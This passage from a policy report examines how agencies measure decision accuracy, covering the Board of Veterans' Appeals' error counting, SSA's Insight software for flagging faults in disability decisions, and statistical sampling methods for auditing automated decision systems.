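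The Board objects that the court rarely reverses a decision outright, that the statute does not define adequate reasons, and that many remands follow a settlement that no judge has examined. The first objection has some merit, because a veteran whose case goes back may lose again with a better explanation. The remand rate of over 80% in fiscal years 2019 to 2022 is therefore not the share of veterans who wrongly lost. But a legally correct decision needs adequate reasons, and court officials told GAO that in these settlements the department generally admits that it made a mistake or needs more information.

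The accuracy rate depends on what counts as an error. An earlier GAO review found that the Board's rate for fiscal year 2001 would have been 92% instead of 87% if it had not counted formatting errors. Excluding those errors may be sensible, since they would not lead the court to remand a case. Not counting weak reasons as errors is much harder to defend, because they are the main cause of remands.

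Ho and colleagues concluded from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design. If the team had recorded more errors, judges could have corrected more drafts, but the accuracy rate that the Board reported to Congress would have fallen. At an accuracy rate of 94%, the team raised errors in only about six of every 100 drafts it read, which gave judges little to correct.

The Board did not check whether judges acted on the memoranda. In fiscal year 2022, its reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 draft decisions under the newer appeals process, an accuracy rate of 91.9%. GAO estimated that between 1,620 and 2,220 of that year's 23,529 decisions may have contained errors, but some judges may have corrected the errors before the decisions went out. One official calculated the accuracy rate and no one checked the work. The Board had also lost the original data for two of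 the four years GAO examined.

### Insight at the Social Security Administration

The Social Security Administration (SSA) uses software to search the text of disability decisions for legal faults. When SSA refuses someone disability benefits, an administrative law judge can hear the claim, and the person can then ask SSA's Appeals Council to review the judge's decision. To find someone disabled, the judge must work through up to five steps, which include deciding whether the impairment is severe and whether the person could still do past work or any other work.

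The software, called Insight, extracts these findings from the written decision, compares them with one another and with SSA policy, and flags possible problems. For example, a draft might describe a back condition as severe but include no limit on lifting, or it might limit a claimant to standing for two hours a day but list waitress as a job she could do. Insight links each flag to the relevant policy, and a person decides whether there is a mistake. Insight also calculates facts such as the claimant's age in the period at issue.

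*The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2019) describes two internal studies. One covered about 50,000 cases in the first five months after SSA offered Insight to all the analysts who prepare cases for the Appeals Council.

| | With Insight | Without Insight |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the analyst recorded per case | 0.9 | 0.7 |
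| Cases that a senior official returned to the analyst for quality problems | 12.6% | 21.5% |

Users also finished cases 4.7 days faster on average. These results are encouraging, but analysts chose whether to use Insight, and more careful analysts may have been keener to try it. Some of the extra errors that users recorded could also have been false. The lower return rate is better evidence, because a second person judged the work.

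The other study examined two types of flag and found that more than 86% were right. This figure does not show how many errors were missed, and one user told the auditors about a decision with several legal errors that Insight had not flagged. Of 274 users who answered a survey, 219 found the flags accurate and 203 found them useful.

SSA had spent over $3.4 million on Insight and hoped that judges' offices would use it to correct drafts and so reduce remands by the Appeals Council. The auditors could not tell whether this had happened, because SSA had not compared drafts written with and without the software. The office responsible for disability policy had not reviewed the flags either. If a flag misstates the policy, writers will repeat the mistake in every draft they change in response. Social Security Administration (2024) still lists Insight in its inventory of AI systems and describes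 it as giving staff real-time alerts so that they can fix problems before a case moves on.

The Regulatory Review suggests that such tools could let an agency check every decision continuously, instead of a small sample, which would help it find contradictions and missing findings. But Insight examines the decision more than the claimant's circumstances, and a well-written decision can rest on a false medical record. SSA therefore also needs people to review whole cases. Since 2011 it has reviewed a random selection of favourable decisions before paying benefits, and it also samples decisions that nobody appealed. Together these reviews cover the errors that appeals miss, although the pre-payment review reached only 1.6% of favourable decisions in 2014 and 2015.

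### How many errors a sample should contain

An agency can test an automated system's confidence scores the same way. Suppose it randomly selects 300 decisions that the system made with a confidence of 0.99 and has experts decide those cases again. If the scores are calibrated, about three of the decisions should be wrong.

| Errors found in 300 | Estimated error rate | Plausible range (95% confidence) |
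|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 to about 1% |
| 3 | 1% | 0.3 to 2.9% |
| 6 | 2% | 0.9 to 4.3% |
| 12 | 4% | 2.3 to 6.9% |

If the true error rate were 1%, about one in 12 samples of 300 would contain six or more errors, so an agency that finds six should take a larger sample before blaming the system. Fewer than one in 10,000 samples would contain 12 or more by chance. If the agency found 12 errors and the system had made 50,000 decisions at this level of confidence, the agency should expect about 2,000 of them to be wrong, and at least 1,150, instead of the 500 that the scores imply. A sample of 300 is too small to confirm a score of 0.999, even if it contains no errors.

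The 300 cases should not all come from one undivided pool. If 2% of the claimants have irregular earnings, a random 300 will include about six of them, too few to reveal a problem. The agency can instead stratify the sample, which means dividing the cases by confidence band and by group and sampling each part separately. It then weights the results by the size of each part:

$$\hat{e} = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\cdot\frac{x_h}{n_h}$$

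Here $N_h$ is the number of decisions in part $h$, $N$ is the total across all parts, and $x_h$ is the number of errors among the $n_h$ cases sampled from part $h$. Suppose reviewers find six errors among 300 of the 49,000 decisions about people with steady earnings, and 60 errors among 300 of the 1,000 decisions about people with irregular earnings. The overall estimate is 0.98 × 2% + 0.02 × 20%, or about 2.4%. Dividing the 66 errors by the 600 sampled cases would give 11%, which is not a sound estimate of the error rate for either group or for all decisions together.

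### Deciding the cases again

Reviewers should decide each case without seeing the system's answer or its confidence score, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics arranged for its injury codes. Otherwise automation bias could make the system look more accurate than it is. Reviewers should also be able to contact the claimant, since the file may not show that a fact is missing or outdated.

The reviewers will make mistakes too. If they are wrong in 5% of cases and the system in 1%, they will disagree with the system in about 18 of 300 cases, although the system made only three errors. A second expert should therefore examine every disagreement before the agency counts it as a system error. When the reviewers and the system agree, both may have followed the same faulty manual, so a lawyer should also check a few of those cases directly against the statute.

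The experience of the Board of Veterans' Appeals suggests recording separately whether the facts, the rule, the procedure, the reasons and the outcome were right. An agency that counts only undebatable errors could report that its system is well calibrated even if a court would send back many of the decisions. Outside reviewers, like the federal staff who check the states' work on SNAP, would have less reason to be lenient than the agency's own staff.

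The agency should apply the same review to decisions made by officials. Coglianese and Lai argue that the relevant test of an automated tool is whether it does better than people at the same task. An error rate of 4% is a poor result for a system with a claimed error rate of 1%, but it may be an improvement if officials are wrong in 8% of similar cases. The two samples must contain comparable cases, because a system with a threshold leaves the harder ones to officials.

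An annual sample can miss a sudden change. Suppose the agency reviews 25 decisions a month, and the error rate rises from 1% to 4% for the last three months of the year because of an amended statute or a fault in imported tax data. The year's sample of 300 would contain about five errors on average, which would not look unusual. A separate sample of 300 decisions made after the change would contain about 12. The agency should draw a separate sample whenever the law, the data or the model changes. If a mistaken refusal would be hard to undo, it should also hold back automatic refusals until it has the results.
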